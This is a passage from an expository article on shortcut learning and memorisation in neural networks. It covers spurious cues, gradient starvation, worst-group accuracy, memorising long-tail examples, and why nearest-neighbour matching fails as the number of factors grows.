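# Shortcut learning and memorisation in neural networks: why nearest-neighbour matching fails as the number of factors grows

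## Shortcuts, memorisation and new combinations: the basic ideas

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the program's outputs match the answers attached to a set of examples. Training scores only how well the outputs match, not how the network produces them, so a network can score well through shortcut learning or memorisation. In shortcut learning, the network solves a task with an unintended rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In memorisation, it stores the answers to individual training examples. Both strategies can fail when a test combines familiar elements in a new way.

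Suppose each picture in a collection shows a square or a circle, coloured red or blue, on a background of grass or sand. The pictures vary in three *factors* (shape, colour and background), each of which takes one of two *values*. A *combination* is one choice of value for every factor, such as "red square on grass", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In general, k factors with v values each give v^k combinations, which soon outnumber the pictures in any training set as k grows. A network is trained to name the colour and shape in each picture. Its training set may contain thousands of pictures with small differences in position and shade, but they show only three combinations: red squares on grass, blue squares on grass, and red circles on sand. All six values appear in training, but the other five combinations never do.

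An *in-distribution* test uses new pictures from the same source as the training data, with the same three combinations in the same proportions. Statisticians call this "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. An *out-of-distribution* test can use any different source, such as one that includes blurred pictures or a green hexagon. A *compositional test set* is more specific, consisting of combinations that the experimenters deliberately held out of training, although each individual value appeared in training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses such tests, built from pairs such as a colour and a shape that never occurred together in training. A network that answers correctly on them shows *compositional generalisation*.

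Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, grade how new a held-out combination is by the number of factors it shares with the closest training combination, from none (the values themselves are new) to all (an ordinary in-distribution test). They count only factors that affect the answer, here colour and shape, so a blue circle is new but a red square on sand is not. Counting the background as well is more useful for studying shortcuts, because shortcuts often rely on factors that should not affect the answer.

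### Rules that fit the training data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into nested groups. The largest group contains every possible rule for turning a picture into an answer. Most of these rules are useless, but some get all the training pictures right. Some of those overfit, which means they fail on new in-distribution pictures. Of the rules that pass the in-distribution test, some are shortcuts, which fail on out-of-distribution pictures. The remaining rule is the intended one. People decide which rule is intended, and the training data may not reveal their choice.

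A toy task from Geirhos and colleagues shows how easily this goes wrong. They drew 4,000 training images, half containing a star and half a moon. The stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and the moons only in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate these images: one uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three work equally well on an in-distribution test, so the result doesn't reveal which rule a network uses. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images. When they placed the stars and moons anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to classify by location.

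The location rule is not even especially simple from a human point of view. Knowing that an object sits in the top half does not help, and neither does knowing that it sits on the left; the rule needs both facts together. It was still the rule that this network found. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, scored 100% on both sets of images. The version in this experiment also averaged its filter outputs over the whole canvas before answering, which throws away most of the information about where an object is. So the same 4,000 images led to a shortcut in one design and not in the other. (Randomising position does not rule out pixel counting, though. That would take a test with random sizes.)

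Networks with the same design can still learn different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks with equivalent in-distribution scores often behave very differently in real use, and that arbitrary choices in training can cause these differences. Networks trained in the same way can therefore have different defects, which suggests that the data alone do not determine every shortcut.

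The scheme is a good working definition, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. In robustness research, for example, the term can mean any feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input will break.

One real case that Geirhos and colleagues describe is a pneumonia detector from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on scans from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so the hospital alone is a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking the scans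 only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (0.5 is guessing). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana scans. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the scan, was right for more than 99.9% of scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

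Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates were very different, its scores rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. Geirhos and colleagues say the network had not learned much about pneumonia, which seems too harsh, because it still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone, where recognising the hospital is no help. It more likely used both real signs of disease and a shortcut, and its in-distribution score reflects both.

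The problem persists in much larger and newer systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image-understanding benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat all the leading models and radiologists on the benchmark's held-out test set. These results prove that the shortcut exists in the benchmarks, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one.

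### Memorisation and the random-label experiment

"Memorisation" is a loose word, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a definition that makes it measurable. Train a network many times with a certain example in the training set, and many times with that example left out. The example's memorisation value is then

P(correct on the example, when included) − P(correct on the example, when left out).

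Suppose the training pictures in the running example include a single blue square on sand. A network that infers shape from the background will get this picture wrong unless it has trained on it, so the picture's memorisation value is close to 1. The same network will classify an ordinary red square on grass correctly whether or not it has trained on that picture, so the value there is close to 0. If the network used shape itself, the blue square on sand would also have a value close to 0. The value therefore depends on the training procedure and the rest of the data as well as the picture.

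The first of these networks holds a general rule and a stored exception at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the ability to do both a hallmark of modern networks.

Neural networks can memorise large training sets even when the labels are random, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that no pattern connected pictures to labels. A network of the Inception type reached 100% accuracy on this training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, which has over a million images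 in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with pure noise. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

By Feldman and Zhang's definition, a network that fits random labels memorises every image it fits. A network trained without one of the CIFAR-10 images has a one in ten chance of predicting that image's random label, so each fitted image has a memorisation value of about 0.9.

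The result showed that networks can store their training data, contrary to a common belief that they generalise because they cannot. The experiment does not settle whether they do so when the labels make sense. No one has fully explained why networks that fit their training data perfectly so often do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple rules, lacks a theorem connecting the simplicity of a single rule to its success on new data.

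Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting point. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they disagreed with one another, though each was confident. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed. Attri and Guth also found that each example needed fewer repetitions when the training set was larger, even though the labels had nothing in common. If a network stored every example in a separate slot, the number of repetitions should not depend on the other examples. "Lookup table" therefore describes what such a network achieves on its training data, but is only a rough guide to how it works.

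### What each strategy answers on a missing combination

A network could fit the training pictures of squares and circles perfectly in any of three ways. The *shortcut* identifies the colour correctly but infers the shape from the background, answering "square" for grass and "circle" for sand. The *lookup table* stores an answer for each whole combination seen in training. The *factor rule* identifies the colour whatever the shape and background, identifies the shape whatever the colour and background, and puts the two words together. All three also pass an in-distribution test, provided the lookup table recognises a combination despite small differences in position and shade.

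They differ on the missing combinations. The table below adds nearest-neighbour matching, which measures how similar two pictures are by counting the factors that have the same value in both.

| Strategy | Blue circle on sand | Red square on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | blue circle: right | red circle: wrong |
| Lookup table | no entry | no entry |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | red circle: wrong | tie between red square and red circle |
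| Factor rule | blue circle: right | red square: right |

The shortcut gives the right answer for the blue circle only because sand and circles still go together in that picture. An experimenter who held out only this combination would miss the shortcut, so the failures a compositional test can detect depend on which combinations are held out.

A pure lookup table cannot answer a new input, but a real network always gives some answer. *Nearest-neighbour matching* is the natural way to extend the table. It gives a new input the answer of the most similar training example, or a weighted average of the answers of several similar ones. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, treat the method as the ideal memoriser because it keeps every training example and can still respond to any input. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace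 the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* in the eleventh century. They credit Cover and Hart with proving in 1967 that, with enough data, the method's error rate is at most twice the best achievable. Matching can therefore work very well on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Cohen and colleagues also found that networks behave like nearest-neighbour matching on new data when they generalise, but not when they overfit.

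Cover and Hart's guarantee assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data, and compositional tests are designed to break that assumption. The closest stored picture to the blue circle on sand is the red circle on sand, so the method returns "red circle". A similarity measure that puts most weight on colour would instead pick the blue square on grass and return "blue square". No similarity measure can produce the right answer if the method copies a single stored label, because no training picture is labelled "blue circle".

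The red square on sand has two closest neighbours, and only one has the right answer, so the prediction depends on how distance is measured. If the measure compares pixels, the large sandy background will probably decide the match, and matching then makes the same mistake as the shortcut. Chen and Shah stress that a poor choice of distance can make prediction impossible. Running two searches, one comparing only colours and the other only shapes, and joining the results would get every missing combination right, but the two distances would already contain the factor rule.

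The same three kinds of rule also appear outside image tasks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, the task is to accept strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training data is all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists these two fits the data perfectly but wrongly rejects 000111. In the second, the task is to decide whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. If every negative training example puts the points on separate rings, the shortcut of checking whether the points are connected fits the data just as well as the correct rule, but it fails when two points share a ring without being opposite.

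A small experiment by Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, is close to the running example. Abramov trained a convolutional network on images of three shapes in four colours, gave each of the 12 combinations its own label, and held two combinations out. The network scored over 99% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the missing ones, in every run. The 0% is not very surprising, because training never rewarded the outputs for the two missing labels. Abramov then froze the rest of the network and retrained only its last layer, with targets that gave partial credit to labels sharing a colour or shape word. Average accuracy on the missing combinations rose to 77% for one held-out pair and 41% for another. The new targets gave some information about which labels belong together, but the frozen layers were not trained on those targets, so they had already separated colour from shape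 to some degree.

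## How training settles on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions

Several rules can fit the same training pictures, and the training procedure affects which one a network learns. Almost all networks learn by *gradient descent*, which summarises the network's errors in a single number, the *loss*. It calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's adjustable numbers, or *weights*, would alter the loss. The list of these effects is the *gradient*. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so once the network has learned one feature that accounts for most of the training labels, gradient descent does little to make it learn others.

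### Cows, camels and the first update

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a standard example in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose a training set holds 100 cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. The background alone gives the right answer for 190 of the 200 pictures, and shape gives it for all 200. The paper's simplest model has only two weights, one for background and one for shape, so we can follow its training by hand.

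In this example, shape gives a signal of +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Backgrounds fill most of a picture and are easier to pick up, so grass gives +3 and sand −3. The model multiplies each signal by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the picture shows a cow. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a cow.

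Each picture pushes on a weight in proportion to the signal and to the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. At the start, that probability is 0.5 for every picture. All 200 pictures push the shape weight in the same direction, so the average push is 0.5. The background weight is pushed one way by 190 pictures and the other way by 10, so the average push is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 1.35. If the first update moves each weight by exactly its average push, a cow on grass gets a total of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, so its probability of the right answer rises to 99%. A cow on sand gets 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, and its probability of the right answer drops to 3%.

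| Source of the push on the shape weight | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 190 typical pictures | 0.475 | 0.010 |
| 10 exceptions | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.059 |

The shapes in the typical pictures are as informative as before, but their contribution to the gradient has shrunk by a factor of 48. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the ten exceptions.

In the two-weight model, only shape can explain the exceptions, so they slowly move it back towards the right rule. A real network has millions of weights and can also use details specific to each picture, such as a particular fence behind a particular cow. It can lower its loss on the five cows on sand by linking those details to the answer "cow". The loss is then close to zero on all 200 pictures, the gradient shrinks, and training ends with a background rule plus ten memorised exceptions. A new cow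 on sand has none of the memorised details, so the network classifies it as a camel.

### Why the easy feature wins

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this shrinking push *gradient starvation*: frequent features starve rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the fully trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

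dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the final response to feature j. They proved that this happens to the weaker of two features when the examples mix the two and the network trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The proof covers very wide networks whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights, so for ordinary networks the evidence comes from experiments.

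One experiment trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow straight gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies, such as penalising large weights, restored the curved boundary.

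In a second experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using colours that agreed with the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training gave 23.7% test accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They then added a penalty on large output scores, which stops the strong feature from driving the loss to zero, so the other features still receive some gradient. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network had still learned the colour: on images with the digit removed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. Its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. Because the penalty was tuned on the test conditions, the result is good evidence for the mechanism but not for a practical remedy.

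Gradient starvation explains why a second feature stays unlearned, but it explains less about which feature is learned first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) propose that it is the simplest one, meaning the feature that needs the fewest straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows. They stacked pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these pairs. Swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to the networks' answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these network designs scored 95.4% when it had only the vehicles, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

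A more surprising result came from artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and many complex features that each did so 100% of the time. Fully connected networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. When it was present, they relied on it alone and scored about 95% on new data. Most of these networks still fitted over 99% of their training examples. The simple feature alone can't explain that, so they had probably memorised most of the examples where it was wrong, like the ten exceptions among the cows and camels.

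How far this carries over to natural data is less clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The bias may also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can hurt one group even in balanced data if that group's examples are more complex for the model.

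### When shape is just as simple

Simplicity does not fully explain why models learn shortcuts. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks where the intended feature is perfectly reliable and a straight boundary is enough to use it, while the background is only mostly reliable. Trained models still used the background, even though the intended feature was neither uninformative nor complex. The researchers trace this to two kinds of imbalance, or *skew*, in the training data.

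The *geometric skew* concerns the examples themselves. A common way to choose among boundaries that fit all the data is to take the one with the widest gap to the nearest example, which is also the one that needs the smallest weights. Larger sets of real images need larger weights, probably because they contain more odd cases. Classifying every cow and camel by shape is therefore expensive. It is cheaper to let the background handle the 190 typical pictures and use shape just well enough to handle the other ten. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape. For linear models, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the background lies between

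1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6, so switching the background lowers an example's score by at least 1.2. The closest examples have a score of about 1, so the model gets them wrong after the switch. If r = 1, the upper bound is zero and the model doesn't use the background.

The *statistical skew* concerns how often each kind of example appears. In the two-weight model, the widest-gap boundary ignores the background, and training approaches it very slowly. Under an exponential loss, which behaves much like the one used above, the background's contribution to the score levels off at about ½ ln(95/5) ≈ 1.5, where the typical pictures and the exceptions push it equally hard in opposite directions. The contribution of shape grows only with the logarithm of training time. If time is measured as the number of updates multiplied by their step size, shape overtakes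 the background after roughly 10 units but needs more than 5 million to contribute ten times as much as the background. Until then, an unusually vivid background can still overturn the answer.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a false cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one, which added no information and left the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on this unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

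### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that can make a feature "strong". *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their view, the strength s_i in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two. They built datasets in which they could vary each property independently, and measured *shortcut bias* as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction matters because even an optimal classifier makes some use of a partly reliable cue when the main feature is imperfect.

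When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and weak in purely linear models. It also appeared in a standard image network trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where both colours carried information about the label. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate on birds with a misleading background.

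According to their theory, a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind of nonlinear unit, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 95% of the time has μ ≈ 1.64, and one that is right 99% of the time has μ ≈ 2.33, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than about 1.4 times as available. However, the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative of an approximate model, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

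Hermann and colleagues test whether making a feature more available increases a model's reliance on it after training, and they find hardly any such bias in linear models. Nagarajan and colleagues find linear models that depend on the background, but the two results are compatible because Nagarajan and colleagues show that a lopsided dataset can cause reliance without extra availability. Real data can have both problems, and a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label.

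The explanations suggest different fixes for the cows and camels. Adding copies of the ten exceptions would remove the statistical skew but not the geometric one. Cropping the pictures around the animals would make the background less available. Collecting many new pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass would be the most direct fix, because the background would stop predicting the label.

### Worst-group accuracy and larger models

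Average accuracy hides all this, since exceptions are rare in an in-distribution test as well. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and report the accuracy of the group with the lowest score, the *worst-group accuracy*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on three datasets:

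- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" go along with contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs contain such a word although the second sentence follows from the first.

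They compared standard training with *group DRO* (short for distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
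| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group but still misclassified most new photos of blond men. This explains why group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. If a network has already fitted every example, no group has a high loss for the method to reduce. Without such limits, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and improved it by less than a point on MultiNLI, although it did raise it to 76.9% on Waterbirds. The early-stopped version lowered average accuracy by between one and four points.

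Making the network larger can make things worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and gave examples from small groups more weight in the loss. The narrowest network couldn't fit everything. Its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new faces. The widest networks had no training error at all, but their worst-group error on new faces was over 60%, even though their average error was lower. (Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.)

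Their explanation is that a large network favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the two-weight model, shape was a perfect signal, but suppose that unusual poses make it misleading in 40 of the 200 pictures. A network that relies on shape then has to memorise those 40, while one that relies on background has to memorise only ten. Sagawa and colleagues proved, in a simplified linear model, that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of memorised examples, so a preference for small weights favours the background. If shape were misleading in only four pictures, the same preference would favour shape. Their simulations fit this account. Larger models did worse on the smallest groups when 90% of the examples followed the false cue and the cue was less noisy than the true feature. When the groups were equal in size, or the false cue was removed, larger models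 did better.

The account also explains why giving exceptions extra weight doesn't help large networks. Counting an exception ten times changes the loss, but once a network can fit every example, it doesn't change which boundary has the smallest weights. Removing typical examples does change that boundary. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on all the data. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's 11.3%.

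Balancing and group DRO both require someone to know the groups in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates finding them for text. A language model proposes possible false cues as short programs that check whether a text contains them. The method keeps the cues that correlate with a label, removes each one from some texts while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. This last step is important because the network may not use every cue in the data. Of ten candidate cues in MultiNLI, the text classifier BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. On comments labelled for toxicity, retraining the last layer on groups found this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with groups labelled by hand.

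### Agents that learn a false cue for using a tool

A shortcut can also affect the steps a system takes to reach its answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to use two tools, web search and a program that runs Python code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The training set held 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a line naming a web index as the source, to every factual question.

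After training, the researchers put the same cue in front of mathematics problems. The rate of search calls on school-level problems was 40.1% with the cue and 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Accuracy on the school-level problems was almost the same with and without the cue (83.0% and 84.4%) because the model could ignore the search results, so a test of final answers alone would have missed the shortcut.

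A needless search that still leads to the right answer earns full reward, so training does not discourage it, whereas a cow on sand produces a large loss that training can reduce. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second language model judge each tool call, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. Search calls on mathematics problems fell to between 0% and 0.3%, and accuracy did not drop.

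Adding cues that suggested Python to the mathematics problems had no comparable effect. The model had improved a great deal on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a false cue only for a tool it has learned to use well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since a Python-like cue attached to the factual questions raised search calls by at most 3.5 percentage points. When one cue accompanied search 80% of the time, the shortcut was clear (11.7 points on the harder problems), but at 70% it disappeared. These are single training runs of one model with only two tools, and search and Python differ in other ways too, so the link with competence is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

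### When memorising exceptions pays

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that on many kinds of data a learner cannot get close to the best possible accuracy without memorisation. Natural data often contain a few common kinds of example and a *long tail* of many rare ones, such as cows seen from directly above. In a training set of n examples, many rare kinds appear exactly once. The learner cannot tell whether such an example is mislabelled or is the only representative of a kind that will turn up again. If the frequencies are long-tailed, a kind seen once makes up about 1/n of future data on average.

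Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are the only ones of their kind. Each kind makes up about 1/10,000 of new data, so together they make up about 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 20%. A learner that does not fit single examples may get much of that 20% wrong. One that fits them all will also store some mistakes, but these do less harm. The argument assumes that nothing else in the data reveals the answer for a rare kind, since a learner does not need to memorise what a general rule covers.

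Feldman and Zhang tested the idea with the memorisation value defined earlier. They trained thousands of networks on random parts of the training data and looked for memorised training images that helped a network classify a particular test image correctly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images had this effect. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 images at random. Each of these training images usually looked very similar to the test image it helped with. This strongly supports Feldman's argument, although the size of the effect is somewhat overstated because Feldman and Zhang chose the images for their influence on the same test set. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) adds that some models can recombine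 rare features they have memorised separately.

A shortcut can reduce error on in-distribution data. For example, a desert background helps a model recognise camels as long as the camels in the data are in deserts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a false cue and in-distribution error, so removing the cue can raise that error.

Whether memorising an exception helps therefore depends on what the network would do instead. When Sagawa and colleagues (2019) stopped standard training early on Waterbirds, the network had fitted only 7.1% of the training examples in its worst group, and its worst-group accuracy on new images was 6.7%. Training until it had fitted them all raised that accuracy to 60.0%. On CelebA the accuracy rose from 25.0% to 41.1%, and on MultiNLI it hardly changed. Longer training alters other things as well,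 but for a network that already relies on the background, fitting the exceptions seems much better than ignoring them. Early-stopped group DRO did much better still on Waterbirds, reaching 86.0% by making the network learn more about the birds.

Memorising can also damage a general rule a network has already learned. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial language with six classes of ten words each. Every sentence followed one of two patterns of classes, and many combinations of words never appeared in training. A model that has learned the patterns, but not which sentences it trained on, can save 14.5 bits per sentence compared with guessing every word at random. Early in training, all the models approached this figure equally fast on familiar and new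 sentences. The larger models then exceeded it on familiar sentences, which is possible only by memorising them, and became steadily worse on new ones. The smallest model stayed close to 14.5 bits on both throughout the million updates.

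## Why the number of combinations outgrows any training set

Memorising an example helps with new inputs that closely resemble it. When inputs vary in only a few factors, a large training set contains a close match for almost any new input. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations, so close matches soon become rare. Suppose every factor has ten values and a training set holds one million examples, each picked at random with all combinations equally likely.

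### How many combinations a training set contains

With k factors of v values each, there are M = v^k combinations. One random example misses a particular combination with probability 1 − 1/M, so N independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. For large M this is very close to e^(−N/M). The share of all combinations that the training set contains is therefore about

1 − e^(−N/M).

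| Factors (k) | Combinations (M) | Average copies of each (N/M) | Share of combinations seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The share of combinations that the training set contains drops from nearly all to almost none over about four extra factors. With more data, the same drop happens at a higher number of factors. A training set of one billion examples would contain 63% of the combinations at nine factors instead of six, but still only 0.1% at twelve.

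Datasets that include every combination therefore have to stay small. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard ones. Shapes3D, which contains images of computer-drawn solids, has six factors and 480,000 combinations. MPI3D, which contains images of scenes with a robot arm, has seven factors and 1,036,800 combinations. Adding a factor with ten values to Shapes3D would increase it to 4.8 million images.

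### How far away the nearest example is

A missing combination would matter less if the training set contained one that was almost the same. The distance between two combinations can be measured by counting the factors in which they differ. To build a combination that differs from a test input in exactly j factors, choose the j factors, which can happen in C(k, j) ways, and give each of them one of its v − 1 other values. The number of combinations within distance r is then

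C(k, 0) + C(k, 1)(v − 1) + C(k, 2)(v − 1)² + … + C(k, r)(v − 1)^r.

Multiplying this by N/M gives the expected number of training examples within that distance.

| Differing factors, at most | Examples in range, 9 factors | Examples in range, 12 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 891 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 8,331 | 50 |

The nearest training example is probably at the smallest distance where the expected number of training examples is well above zero. With nine factors, it differs from the test input in exactly two about 87% of the time. With twelve factors, it differs in exactly four about 81% of the time. A training example picked at random differs in 10.8 of the 12 factors on average, so the nearest one is much closer, but a third of its factors are still wrong.

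Each further reduction in distance also requires a larger increase in data. With twelve factors, reducing the typical distance from four factors to three multiplies the data needed by about 20. Going from three to two multiplies it by about 30, from two to one by about 50, and from one to an exact match by 109.

In real datasets, the distance from a test example to its nearest training example depends on the dataset's design as well as its size. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, measured this distance in gSCAN, a task in which a simulated agent follows written instructions in a grid of 36 cells. Although the training set has 367,933 examples, the closest training layout differed from the test layout in about 10 cells on average. In ReaSCAN, a related dataset, the closest layouts were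 nearly identical to the test layouts. Spilsbury and colleagues think this is because ReaSCAN's makers wrote many instructions for each layout instead of generating many layouts.

### What copying a neighbour costs

Suppose each input has twelve factors, and a learner copies the answer from a training example that differs from the test input in four of them. Suppose also that every set of four factors is equally likely to differ. If the question is about a single factor, such as colour, the copied answer is right whenever colour is among the eight factors that match, which happens 8/12 = 67% of the time.

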